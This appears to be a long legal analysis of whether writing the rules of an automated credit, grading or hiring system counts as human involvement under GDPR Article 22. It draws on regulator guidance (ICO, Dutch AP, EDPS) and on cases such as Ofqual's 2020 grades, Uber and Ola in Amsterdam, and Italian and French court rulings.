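The ICO also requires human involvement to happen before the controller applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change the result. In its example, a retail bank's system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. A human looks at an individual case only if the customer challenges the outcome, so the ICO finds no meaningful involvement. Human involvement can therefore affect the legal classification only after there is an individual case to consider and before the outcome takes effect.

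### Between the decision and its effects

In its October 2024 advice on EU law, the AP is more exact about the timing. It places the human between the decision and its effects, not between, for example, the application and the decision. The AP calls any choice by a system a decision if it has consequences for an individual. On this view, the system makes its choice, and a person then assesses whether that choice is right in the particular case before it affects the citizen. To do this, the official has to know how the selection rule works and how it shapes the final result.

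The AP added that if meaningful human involvement takes place before the decision, the decision is by definition no longer fully automated. It was discussing the period between an application and the decision on it, when there is already a person whose case somebody can consider. It did not refer to work on the system before anyone applies. Read without that context, the AP's statement could help the lender, because its policy author acted before the decision.

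In its 2025 consultation draft, the AP was more flexible about when human involvement happens. An assessor may make the decision at the end, using information from the algorithm, or come in earlier, when the algorithm has dealt with only one aspect of the case. People may also step in at several points. The AP considers merely checking finished output less meaningful, especially if nobody can tell how the algorithm reached it, because the decision has essentially already been made. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that provides several pieces of data from which the assessor draws a conclusion. Some respondents went further, according to the AP's summary of the replies, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). They said that an algorithm should not present the assessor with a final decision at all, and that the human should come in earlier.

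The AP and these respondents were concerned about reviewers who see a result too late to think independently about it. Involving reviewers earlier gives them more influence over the case in front of them. The lender might argue that design is therefore the best stage for human involvement because it is the earliest, but moving human involvement to before the case exists would reduce that influence.

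The draft also lets several people share the work, an arrangement it calls "team-in-the-loop". If no one person understands both the subject and the software, those who decide on the substance can work with colleagues who know the algorithm. Alternatively, different people can check the input, evaluate the system's findings on particular points and assess the final output. A policy author could be a useful member of such a team but not its only member, because in both arrangements somebody works on the individual's case.

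The AP published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help and says that the guidance does not address when an outcome is a "decision". The final version keeps the draft's themes of people, technology, process and governance. The database Digital Policy Alert, in *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), lists appropriate timing, manageable workloads and genuine authority to override the system among the guidance's requirements.

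Two weeks later, the AP applied this guidance to systems built largely on human-written rules. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to a letter of 8 August, covers more than 100 tools that the Dutch tax service uses to select cases for attention. The service had used machine learning to set the criteria or their weights in only a small number of these tools. For 40% of them, the criteria came from what the service called general experience.

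The AP defined involvement as meaningful when an assessment by a human, instead of the computer, determines the effects. It asked for this involvement between the selection and any legal or significant effects, so it plainly did not mean to include the lender's policy author, even though that person's assessment of risk determined the refusal. The tax service had reported human involvement for more than three quarters of its tools, and the AP told it to examine whether that involvement was meaningful. For the others, where there was none or the service did not know, it had to examine whether the tool was making automatic decisions with such effects. Neither inquiry would have been necessary for most of the tools if writing the criteria had been enough. The AP is a regulator, not a court, and did not directly discuss the argument from rule design, but this is a clear example of an EU authority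 not counting human-written criteria as meaningful human involvement under Article 22.

The Spanish data protection authority published its own criteria in a blog post in 2024. As the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises them, the authority asks whether the person has the power or the task of modifying the outcome, is trained to evaluate it, and is free from pressure either to dispute it or to leave it alone. The person also needs the means to use these abilities, including enough time and timely information about the specific case. The decision process must provide for a person to intervene in time, but the lender's process runs from application to refusal with no point at which someone can do so. The policy author therefore has no opportunity to intervene, however competent and independent she is.

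### Oversight before a system goes live

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, comes closest to the lender's view. In its September 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the EDPS accepts that human oversight can occur before deployment, and that human judgement during design can help keep a system in line with ethical standards and regulations. The paper covers both systems that run on predefined rules and systems that use AI.

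Even so, the EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential stage, because an operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene before the output takes effect. Its definition of oversight requires at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A policy author who moves on to other work after launch does not fill this role.

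The EDPS also states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, so the lender cannot cite it as authority on what "solely" means. In any case, a person can oversee a system, as the Expert Group's human on the loop does, without being involved in any individual decision.

In May 2026 the EDPS followed up with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It defines human oversight as measures to minimise negative effects on individuals "during and after the operation" of a system, which leaves out design. It adds that oversight is no substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the EDPS considers its design deficient and says an institution should not put it into production before dealing with the risks. An institution therefore needs both good design and oversight. The checklist is a tool for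 self-assessment, not for establishing compliance, so it does not settle the legal question either.

### Batch approval, referral and a changed rule

Suppose the lender, worried about Article 22, asks a manager to approve the day's refusals before the letters go out. Her screen lists 300 applicants with their incomes and missed payments, above a button marked "approve all". If she spends half an hour on the list, each applicant gets six seconds. She acts at the right time and may have full authority to remove a name, but it is doubtful that she considers any applicant's case. The AP's draft sets no minimum time because the right amount depends on the context, but it warns that involvement becomes less meaningful as the time shrinks. Under the ICO's draft, the manager would have to meet the criteria for each of the 300 applicants.

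The manager can approve applications in a batch and still decide each one herself. With 15 applications and a free afternoon, she could read every file, change the results she disagrees with and sign once at the end. Her signature would then record 15 human decisions. If she instead approves the batch because a refusal rate of 22% looks normal, she has checked the system without considering any individual applicant. A similar check can be useful as an audit, and the EDPS checklist suggests sampling a share of the decision logs, for example 10%. Sampling can reveal a bad rule, but it does not involve a human in the decisions outside the sample, or in those inside it if the outcomes have already taken effect.

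The lender might prefer to send only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the software refuses everyone below 1,400 euros and refers applicants between 1,400 and 1,600 to a reviewer. The applicant on 1,480 now gets a human decision, if the reviewer has the time and the power to make one, but the software alone still refuses an applicant on 1,200.

The AP divided Dutch tax returns in the same way. Assessments that the system issues alone fall under Article 22. When the system flags a return, an official checks, among other things, whether the assumption behind the flag is true of that taxpayer. The resulting assessment falls outside Article 22 as long as the official knows how the selection rule works.

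Referral therefore changes the status only of the cases that reach a person. The lender cannot say that a reviewer was available to the applicant on 1,200 euros if his case had been doubtful, because the referral rule had already classified it as clear. That classification may be wrong, for instance if the clerk typed 1,200 instead of 2,100. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases without an explicit mechanism for doing so. In its example, a welfare system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with a person's declared income. Somebody has to anticipate such conflicts and write them into the system, so the referral rule, like the lending rule, works only for the situations its author foresaw.

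A more cautious lender could refer every refusal to a person and automate only the approvals, which would put human involvement where applicants most want it. The approvals would remain solely automated, and according to the AP's 2024 advice, a decision can affect someone significantly even if its consequences are favourable. Few customers are likely to complain about an approval, but in Dublin the lender would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

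In the last arrangement, the policy author hears about the applicant on 1,480 euros, reads his file, finds the result foolish and lowers the limit to 1,450. If the refusal has already taken effect, she played no part in it, and her change helps only later applicants unless the lender runs his application again. If his result is still pending, she has considered his circumstances, had the power to change his result and used it in time. Provided that she looked at all the relevant data, this meets the substance of both the Working Party's test and the ICO's, even though she changed the rule for everybody.

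Another applicant, on 1,470 euros, was waiting in the same queue and gets a loan because of the same change. The rule's author never saw that application, so the decision on it is solely automated. If she had read the first applicant's file just as carefully but left the limit at 1,500, she would still have been meaningfully involved in his refusal, because a reviewer who agrees with the system has still reviewed the case. She wrote the rule that applied to both applicants, but she considered only the first while she could still change his result.

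## Disputes in which organisations pointed to human work elsewhere in the process

Organisations accused of taking solely automated decisions usually answer that people worked on some part of the process. In 2020 a public body gave this answer about the grades of hundreds of thousands of pupils in England.

### England's calculated grades

The British government cancelled the summer 2020 school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, designed a statistical model to produce grades instead, and the exam boards that award the qualifications applied it. The UK had left the EU but was still in its transition period, so the EU's GDPR applied.

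Ofqual (2020) described the process in a privacy impact statement. In each subject, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils by ability. The exam board then ran the model in two steps.

The first step predicted how many of each grade the school would get in a subject, without assigning grades to individual pupils. For A levels, the exams that decide university entry, the model started from the school's results in that subject between 2017 and 2019. It then compared the current pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, with those of earlier pupils, and moved the predicted grades up or down accordingly. The second step assigned the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

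Suppose the model predicts two As, five Bs, eight Cs and five Ds for a biology class of 20. The pupil in seventh place gets a B and the pupil in eighth place gets a C. The eighth pupil's teachers may have estimated a B, but neither step uses their estimate, so the C stands. (Ofqual made different arrangements for schools with few candidates.)

Ofqual accepted that the process had "automated elements as well as human elements" and profiled schools, though not individual candidates. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because the model only supported human intervention. Teachers had determined the estimates and rankings, and others at the school had signed them off. Exam-board staff would check the model's results subject by subject, and responsible officers at the boards could reject the awards or ask for more scrutiny before signing.

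Ofqual had also chosen the model's inputs, tested a range of versions and checked for discriminatory effects. This was the work that most resembled writing a rule, but Ofqual did not claim any of it as human involvement in a pupil's grade.

### Whose work reached a pupil's grade

| Human work | Who did it | Effect on one pupil's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing the model | Ofqual | Affected every grade, but involved no judgement of this pupil's result |
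| Estimating the pupil's grade | Teachers | None in the two steps above |
| Ranking the pupil | Teachers | Settled which of the predicted grades the pupil got |
| Checking results by subject and sometimes by school | Exam-board staff | None, unless an anomaly led staff to this pupil |
| Signing off the awards | Responsible officers at the exam boards | Could hold up or reject awards, without a review of each pupil |

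Ofqual's best argument was the teachers' ranking of pupils. Teachers knew their pupils and judged each one individually before grades were set, and the model could not change their order. If they had swapped the seventh and eighth pupils in the biology class, the seventh would have received the C and the eighth the B. The person who writes the lender's policy never has this kind of contact with an applicant.

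But the teachers were judging how pupils compared with each other, not what grade each pupil deserved. Ofqual planned to publish the model's final details only on results day, so a teacher could not tell whether eighth place would mean a B or a C, and she could not change the grade afterwards. She lacked the authority over the decision that the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines require. Her ranking was an input, although it took far more judgement than typing in a figure from a payslip.

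Exam board officers had that authority, but they used it mainly on totals. If nobody at a school had got an A in biology for three years, and this year's class had GCSE results similar to earlier classes', the model could predict no A at all. An outstanding pupil would then get a B at best, and the national biology results could still look normal. Staff did look into anomalies, and someone whose grade they examined may well have had a human decision, but that doesn't make the decision human for pupils whose grades looked ordinary.

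The teachers and officers together were also not equivalent to one reviewer, because only the teachers knew the pupil and only the officers had power over the grade. Nobody in the process was required to consider whether this pupil should get a C.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an analysis at the time that called it debatable whether the grading was "solely" automated, because schools had provided valuable input. But it added that the algorithm appeared to have generated the grades entirely. The second point is stronger because Article 22 concerns the decision and not the information that goes into it.

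Pinsent Masons' *Exam results put reliance on algorithms in the spotlight* reproduces a statement the ICO made after the A-level results. The regulator reported Ofqual's view that no automated decision-making took place and that teachers and exam-board officers were involved, but did not say whether it agreed. It said that processing must be fair even where decisions are not automated, and told anyone with concerns to go to the exam boards first.

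*A-levels and data protection* (2020), on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, found the statement odd because Ofqual admitted in its own document that the process had automated elements. The two are not quite contradictory, as a process can have automated elements without being solely automated. But in the document, Ofqual did not go so far as to deny that there was any automated decision-making.

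According to the blog, the courts were likely to settle the matter, since several legal challenges were apparently in preparation. On 17 August 2020, four days after the results came out, Ofqual dropped the calculated grades following a public outcry. Pupils received their teachers' estimates unless the model had given them a higher grade. No court ruled on whether Article 22 had applied.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

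A similar defence did reach the courts in the Netherlands. Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers and closed the accounts of some drivers it suspected. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, an entry in a collection of labour rulings, Uber deactivated a driver only after two employees of its risk team had unanimously decided to do so. As described, this process involved people in each case and at the right time. In March 2021, the court of first instance in Amsterdam accepted that the decisions were not solely automated.

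On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers whose account comes from the drivers' side, reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". On the facts, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated. (WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on this appeal records the opposite result, which matches the first-instance ruling and not the other accounts of the appeal.)

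The ruling leaves open that a review by two employees could be enough, but the company has to show what its reviewers contributed, and their number and job titles do not prove it. Uber's defence was better than the lender's in that Uber could name people who had handled the driver's case, but worse in that a symbolic review does not affect the result. The lender's policy author did affect it, by setting the 1,500 euro limit that led to the refusal. The judgment therefore neither supports nor answers the lender's argument.

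The court gave two more judgments that day, on drivers' requests for information. According to WageIndicator, Uber drivers asked about their average ratings, "upfront pricing" and "batched matching", which pairs drivers with passengers. Drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company with a similar app, asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's entry on Ola.

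The drivers had a practical reason to show that these were Article 22 decisions. Metikoš (2023), in an annotation of the three judgments, notes that scholars disagree about whether the access right in Article 15(1)(h) extends beyond such decisions. The drivers had already had some success in the Ola case in 2021, when the lower court ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

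The Court of Appeal went further and held that the assignment of rides, the calculation of prices, the rating of drivers and the fraud scores were all automated decisions. Engineers and managers at the two companies had built these systems and chosen what a fare should depend on, but the court did not treat the results as partly human because of this work. This is some evidence against the lender, but not much. In the Ola case, the court had to decide whether the decisions affected drivers seriously enough and whether Ola could use one of the exceptions, and it could do so without considering whether the engineers' work made the decisions partly human.

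Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

A Dutch court may have to consider the matter again. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a writ from 2026, describes a Dutch foundation's suit against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The foundation claims that Uber sets the drivers' pay and allocates their rides without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. If Uber replies that its staff designed the system, the court would have to address that argument directly. However, the foundation also alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data, so a ruling against Uber might not settle cases in which people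 wrote every rule.

### The Berlin bank

The Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros in the case whose facts are closest to the lender's. The bank's online credit card form asked for the applicant's income, occupation and personal details, and the bank's algorithm combined the answers with data from outside sources before it rejected the application. The authority's press release, BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) ("computer says no"), describes the algorithm as applying criteria and rules that the bank had defined beforehand.

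The authority fined the bank because the bank would not give the customer reasons he could follow when he asked why he had been refused. It did not fine the bank for automating the refusal, for its choice of criteria or for having no reviewer. The authority's summary of its annual report lists the case as a failure of transparency (BlnBDI, 2024). The fine made up more than half of the 549,410 euros in fines that the authority imposed on private bodies in 2023.

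*German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, an account by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), lists the provisions that the bank had broken: the principle of transparent processing in Article 5(1)(a), the right to information in Article 15(1)(h), and Article 22(3). Because Article 22(3) applies only to solely automated decisions, the authority that fined the bank must have classified the refusal as solely automated, even though the bank had written the rules.

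The Berlin fine is therefore the closest thing in EU law to an enforcement decision against the lender's argument. But the dispute was about the explanation the bank owed its customer, not about whether the refusal was partly human because the bank had written the rules, and an authority can leave a point unaddressed if nobody argues it. The same applies to the Hamburg fine, which HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) also presents as a sanction for opaque decisions on credit card applications.

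### An argument without a ruling

Older cases follow the same pattern. In several disputes covered by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's survey of cases up to April 2022, courts were satisfied with some human involvement, often limited. To decide whether people were meaningfully involved, courts and regulators came to look at a controller's whole organisation, including its reporting lines and staff training.

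Two of the survey's cases, both under the 1995 Directive, concern systems where humans contributed mainly to the design, which neither data protection authority accepted as sufficient. In January 2018 the Italian authority found that a car-sharing company used solely automated processing to set personalised rates. The company objected that it did not sort customers into categories, but it lost, paid a fine of 60,000 euros, and lost again in Italy's Supreme Court in November 2021. The French authority held that the national university admission system breached the right not to be subject to automated decisions, and ordered universities to introduce a procedure with meaningful human intervention.

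None of these cases directly settles whether writing the rules itself counts as human involvement, because the organisations defended themselves on other grounds. The outcomes all imply that it does not, but the question appears to be open in both EU and UK courts.

### Employers and their scoring tools

The most direct rejection comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a report on recruitment published with its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The report concerns UK law only. More than 30 employers described their hiring tools to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026, and its main finding was that many of them were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit or investigate them, so the finding is not a ruling against any of them and does not show how common the practice is.

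Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. A typical tool gives each candidate a score for "fit", using weights the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Hiring managers see the scores and select the candidates who go forward. The employers argued that this selection was meaningful human involvement.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers tended to read high scorers' applications and were unlikely to look at the rest. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review everyone only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Candidates who get through a round may therefore have had a human decision, while those rejected in the same round have not.

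High application volumes make automated rejection hard to avoid. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO then noted that hiring managers and technical or psychological specialists help to design and configure the scoring models, but concluded that "this alone is not enough", for the same reason as in its draft guidance. The recruitment report shows how little involvement in design adds in practice. A hiring manager may choose the weight for adaptability in January and reject the candidates rated red in March without reading their applications, so that she influences the outcome twice without considering any of those candidates.

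Employers in this position can keep using their tools, but the ICO expects them either to involve a person meaningfully in each decision about a candidate, or to accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards in the UK GDPR. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the ICO also wrote to 16 organisations, which committed to improve.

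Some employers begin with what they call "kill questions", which candidates can answer only with yes or no, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK or a qualification that the job requires. A wrong answer ends the application. In its *Key findings*, the ICO also holds that this outcome is not a decision, because the system enforces "a static rule" and does not evaluate the candidate's information.

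This goes further than the draft guidance's example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A qualification is a fact about a person's life, and losing the chance of a job is serious. The ICO's position is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that working out a result from such facts amounts to analysis. It also gives the lender in Belfast a better argument than the card example alone did. The lender could recast its rule as two questions: "Is your monthly income at least 1,500 euros?" and "Have you missed fewer than two payments in 24 months?"

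The lender would still have difficulty because its two questions serve to predict default, whereas an employer cannot lawfully hire someone without the right to work. Required qualifications fall between these cases. A surgeon's licence resembles the right to work, but an employer who requires a university degree for an office job may be using it to predict ability, much as the lender uses income. The ICO treats all required qualifications and skills alike, and does not say who checks that a requirement is necessary.

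## The argument that writing the rules is a form of human control

No organisation in these court cases and fines argued that writing the rules was a form of human control. The argument is still serious, because research on public administration and the reasoning of senior courts in Italy and France support part of it.

### The argument step by step

Applied to the lender's rule on income and missed payments, the argument runs as follows:

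1. People chose every condition in the rule and the result that follows from it.
2. The software adds no choice of its own. Given an applicant's figures, it can only return the result that the rule's author laid down.
3. The author therefore settled the outcome of every case that fits the rule.
4. She did so openly and consistently. Anyone who reads the rule can predict the result, and two applicants with the same figures get the same answer.
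5. She and the lender answer for the rule and can change it if it is wrong.
6. An outcome that a person has settled openly and answers for is under human control.
7. A decision under human control is not based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 does not apply.

How people decide when no rule binds them supports the argument. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch officials awarded student grants before automation. The officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis note that an expert system does not make such observations. They also cite research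 finding that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. A defender of the lender can fairly say that a written rule expresses a considered human choice better than these officials' decisions did.

### How discretion moved to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moved discretion to other people instead of abolishing it. In what they call a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens directly and have considerable freedom in applying the law. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that leaves them little freedom. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases, and the most important staff are those who design the system.

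The Dutch grants agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts still had to turn the law into software, define its vague terms and decide how to link one process to another. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new equivalents of the old officials. Their choices could be decisive. The grants system applied its designers' interpretation of the travel expense rules to every student until an administrative court rejected it.

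This is good evidence that people who write rules have real power over outcomes, but not that they take part in individual decisions, which Bovens and Zouridis deny. In their comparison of the three types, human interference with individual cases is "full" at street level, "partial" at screen level and "none" at system level. They describe the designers' work as drafting rules, which calls for political control, and distinguish it from applying rules to individual cases. In a later chapter, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) again associate human judgement of each case with the older kind of organisation.

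They also did not find that designers were already open and accountable. They asked to whom the designers answered, and observed that nobody had explicitly debated whether the change was desirable. They proposed parliamentary supervision of the systems, public access to the decision trees and hardship clauses for unjust results. They also suggested a charter under which staff would assess a citizen's individual situation on request, which would be pointless if the designers had already assessed it.

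### The Italian teachers

The sentence most useful to the lender comes from the Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The dispute began when the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teaching posts under a large 2015 recruitment plan. Some teachers who had asked for upper secondary schools received posts in lower secondary schools, in provinces far from home, while colleagues with lower scores got the posts they wanted. *L'algoritmo, intelligente ma non troppo* (Nicotra and Varone, 2019) reports that the teachers complained that they had received no reasons and that no official had assessed their individual situations.

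The regional administrative court in Lazio dismissed the claim in 2016, partly because the ministry had hired the teachers anyway. In parallel judgments in September 2018, the same court accepted the teachers' argument and held that the ministry had acted unlawfully by leaving the procedure to a preset algorithm. In the court's view, a formula could take account of points, qualifications and personal circumstances, but software could only assist officials, not replace their assessment.

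The Council of State disagreed in judgment 2270/2019 of 8 April 2019. Fasano's *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione* quotes the judgment's central statement that the technical rule in an algorithm remains a general administrative rule, which people build and the machine only applies, even when no person takes part in applying it. On Fasano's reading, the court saw the software as an expression of the authority's will. The court approved of automation in standardised procedures that use objectively verifiable data and involve no discretion. These are largely bound decisions, in which the law fixes the result once the facts are known.

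This supports the lender's claims about who wrote the rule and whose will it expresses. But in the same sentence the court accepted that the machine alone may apply it. The court saw no contradiction between the rule's human origin and its wholly automated application.

The teachers also won their case. The court could not understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and found that the ministry had breached the principles of impartiality, publicity and transparency. It required authorities to disclose who wrote such an algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities they gave it and which data they treated as relevant. They must also explain the formula by stating the legal rule behind it. A rule written by a person is evidently not open for that reason alone, so if the lender keeps its limit of 1,500 euros secret, it loses that part of its argument.

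The April judgment put most of the human work before or after the decision. In *Italy*, a country report on automated administrative decisions, Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) explain that the authority has to select and verify the algorithm in advance, and to keep testing, updating and refining it. After the decision, a judge may have to make "for the first time on a 'human' level" the assessments that the machine made. If the judge is the first person to make them, the people who wrote the rule cannot have made them in writing it.

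The Council of State had described the algorithm's rule as human, but in judgment 8472/2019, of 13 December 2019, it still required that an official be able to check the automated decision and then validate or refute it. It called this principle non-exclusivity. Marchetti (2021), in *La garanzia dello human in the loop alla prova della decisione amministrativa*, considers it stricter than Article 22, whose exceptions for contract, law and consent are so wide that they could neutralise the article's protection.

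It is less clear how much checking the court had in mind. An official who can refute decisions need not look at every one. Galetta and D'Ancona add that non-exclusivity can mean having an internal "algorithm manager" who can explain the system, which is closer to a design role. Yet they link the ability to explain the system with the ability to confirm or reject its decision, which is possible only after the decision exists.

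Italian legislation has followed the December judgment. The Public Contracts Code of 2023 requires a human contribution capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision. A law on artificial intelligence of September 2025 makes a person solely responsible for public measures in which an authority has used AI. These provisions govern Italian public bodies, so they do not bind a lender in Dublin or Belfast. But they show that a legal system can attribute a rule entirely to people and still require human involvement in the decisions it produces.

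### Mastery of the algorithm in France

The French Constitutional Council came even closer to the lender's reasoning in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. Parliament had passed a law that let public authorities make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. The senators who challenged it argued that the administration would be giving up its power to assess individual situations. The Council answered that the law merely allowed the administration to make this assessment through an algorithm alone, under rules and criteria that the controller had defined in advance.

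The Council upheld the provision because of its safeguards. An authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. If secrecy prevents it from explaining them, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either. The provision excludes sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

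The controller must also master the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing was used in their case. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, had proposed this definition of mastery. Its stated aim was to stop authorities from making decisions with algorithms they could no longer master or explain, such as deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. The Council set a slightly different limit, ruling out sole reliance on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the controller's control and validation. A deep learning model that stays fixed after training does not revise its rules, so this prohibition does not obviously cover it, although the duty to explain it may be very hard to meet.

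Mastery is a demanding form of design-level involvement, and in France it helps to make an automated decision permissible. The decision remains just as automated, since the Council described these throughout as decisions based solely on an algorithm, which the law allows as an exception. The lender wants its authorship of the rules to show that its refusals never needed an exception.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American scholars Coglianese and Lehr defend automated government more broadly, arguing that US agencies can use even machine learning within established constitutional and administrative law. One of their reasons is that people have to specify the objective an algorithm pursues, so officials who use one keep the power to set policy. This is a defence of design-level control that extends to systems whose rules nobody wrote. But they were asking whether agencies may lawfully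 automate. They did not interpret Article 22 or claim that setting an objective amounts to considering a person's case.

### Governing every case and considering one

Much of the lender's argument is sound. People chose the conditions, the software only applies them, and whoever wrote the rules settled what would happen to anyone with given figures. The problem is that "human control" can mean either that a person governs a whole class of cases or that a person considers an individual case.

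Dutch speeding fines show the difference between setting a rule and judging a case. Bovens and Zouridis recount that until 1990, the police and prosecutors could take the circumstances into account. If a driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing, the prosecutor could reduce the fine. Under the later system, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Whoever set the amounts determined the size of every speeding fine in the country, but an official looked at an individual case only if the driver appealed.

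A defender may reply that the legislature considered such circumstances and decided that they should not matter. That can be a reasonable choice, and probably a sensible one for minor offences. But it still means that no person assesses the individual driver's case. The legislature's decision is a reason for allowing automatic fines, and it can act on that reason openly through the exception in Article 22(2) for decisions authorised by law.

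A controller's accountability for a decision does not amount to human involvement in it. The GDPR holds the controller responsible for all its processing, whether it uses a hand-written rule, a learned model or a clerk. If that responsibility counted as involvement, no automated decision would fall under Article 22.

In a judgment of February 2020 that consolidated its earlier rulings, the Italian court separately required that the decision be attributable to the body that holds the legal power and that this body be able to verify the decision's logic and lawfulness. Marchetti stresses that the human supervision she discusses involves more than having someone to hold responsible. She also points out that public bodies generally buy their systems from private firms, which raises the question of whether the official or the person who built the source code is supposed to stay in control. A lender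 that licenses its software has the same difficulty, because the person who decided what "income" means may never have worked there.

### Whether authorship would leave Article 22 empty

If writing the rules counted as human involvement, it would be hard to find a solely automated decision, because people write the conditions of every rule-based system and choose the data, target and cut-off score of every learned model. The exceptions in Article 22(2) and the safeguards in Article 22(3) would then have nothing to apply to. This is the most damaging objection, and Bygrave raised it in 2000 against the same argument about the 1995 Directive. It also applies to the UK text, since Parliament can hardly have meant "meaningful human involvement" to include something that every system has.

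A careful defender would therefore limit the argument to systems in which people wrote every step from the applicant's data to the result. Article 22 would still apply to learned models, where training produced the link between data and result. This version avoids the objection in its literal form, and it rests on the sensible idea that the law's main concern should be machines that do things nobody chose.

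But the narrower claim fits the law badly. Recital 71's example of a refused online credit application makes no exception for hand-written rules. Hand-written programs were already familiar when the EU adopted the Directive, and the Dutch grants computer had been deciding applications under detailed legal rules for nearly ten years. The French law also describes decisions as resting solely on an algorithm even when the controller defined their criteria in advance, which the defender says is impossible.

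The argument would also be easy to abuse. Suppose the lender trains a model on 50,000 past loans and the result is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about things such as income and account age. A manager copies its 40 branches into a policy document and signs it. The text now looks like a human-written rule, but the software that applies it may be identical to the software that applied the model. A defender of the argument would have to investigate where each condition came from and how much thought the manager gave it. The same problem arises if the lender asks an AI coding tool to turn its one-sentence policy into software and the generated code determines whether income means pay before or after tax.

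The argument would leave applicants refused by a hand-written rule without the right to ask for human intervention and contest the decision under Article 22(3), even if a clerk had typed 1,200 instead of 2,100. Applicants refused by a learned model would have that right, assuming that the lender relied on contract or consent.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about what Article 22 is for. If it guards against opaque systems that nobody answers for, a published rule with a named author meets much of the concern, but if it guards against deciding an important matter without anyone considering the person, authorship does not meet the concern at all. The structure of the GDPR favours the second view. Articles 13 to 15 already deal with openness, including information about the logic of automated decisions, and Article 5 makes the controller accountable. Article 22(3) adds the rights to obtain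 human intervention and to express a point of view. An applicant does not need those rights to read a rule, and they help only if somebody can listen and respond.

### From fixed rules to learned models and agents

Even the parts of the argument that favour the lender depend on how much of the path to a decision people wrote. The table shows how much of that path people write in each of four systems the lender might use.

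| System | What people write | What they leave open | Can they say in advance what happens to an applicant on 1,480 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every condition and its result | Whether the facts are right | Yes |
| Learned model, fixed after training | The target, the choice of data and the cut-off score | How an applicant's data combine into a score | Only by running the model on all his data |
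| Learned model that keeps retraining | The target and the retraining procedure | The scoring, which changes over time | Only for the version then in use |
| AI agent with written instructions | A task in ordinary language | Which steps to take, what the words mean and how to weigh the facts | At best, what is likely |

The lender's argument requires the result to be fixed in advance, but Marchetti notes that the workings of a learning system can be unpredictable even to its designers. She observes that Italian case law nevertheless treats algorithmic decisions as a single category. Fasano describes the technology in the teachers' case as very simple. The Council of State's remark that people build the rule and the machine only applies it suits a fixed rule, but does not describe a system that derived its own rule from data.

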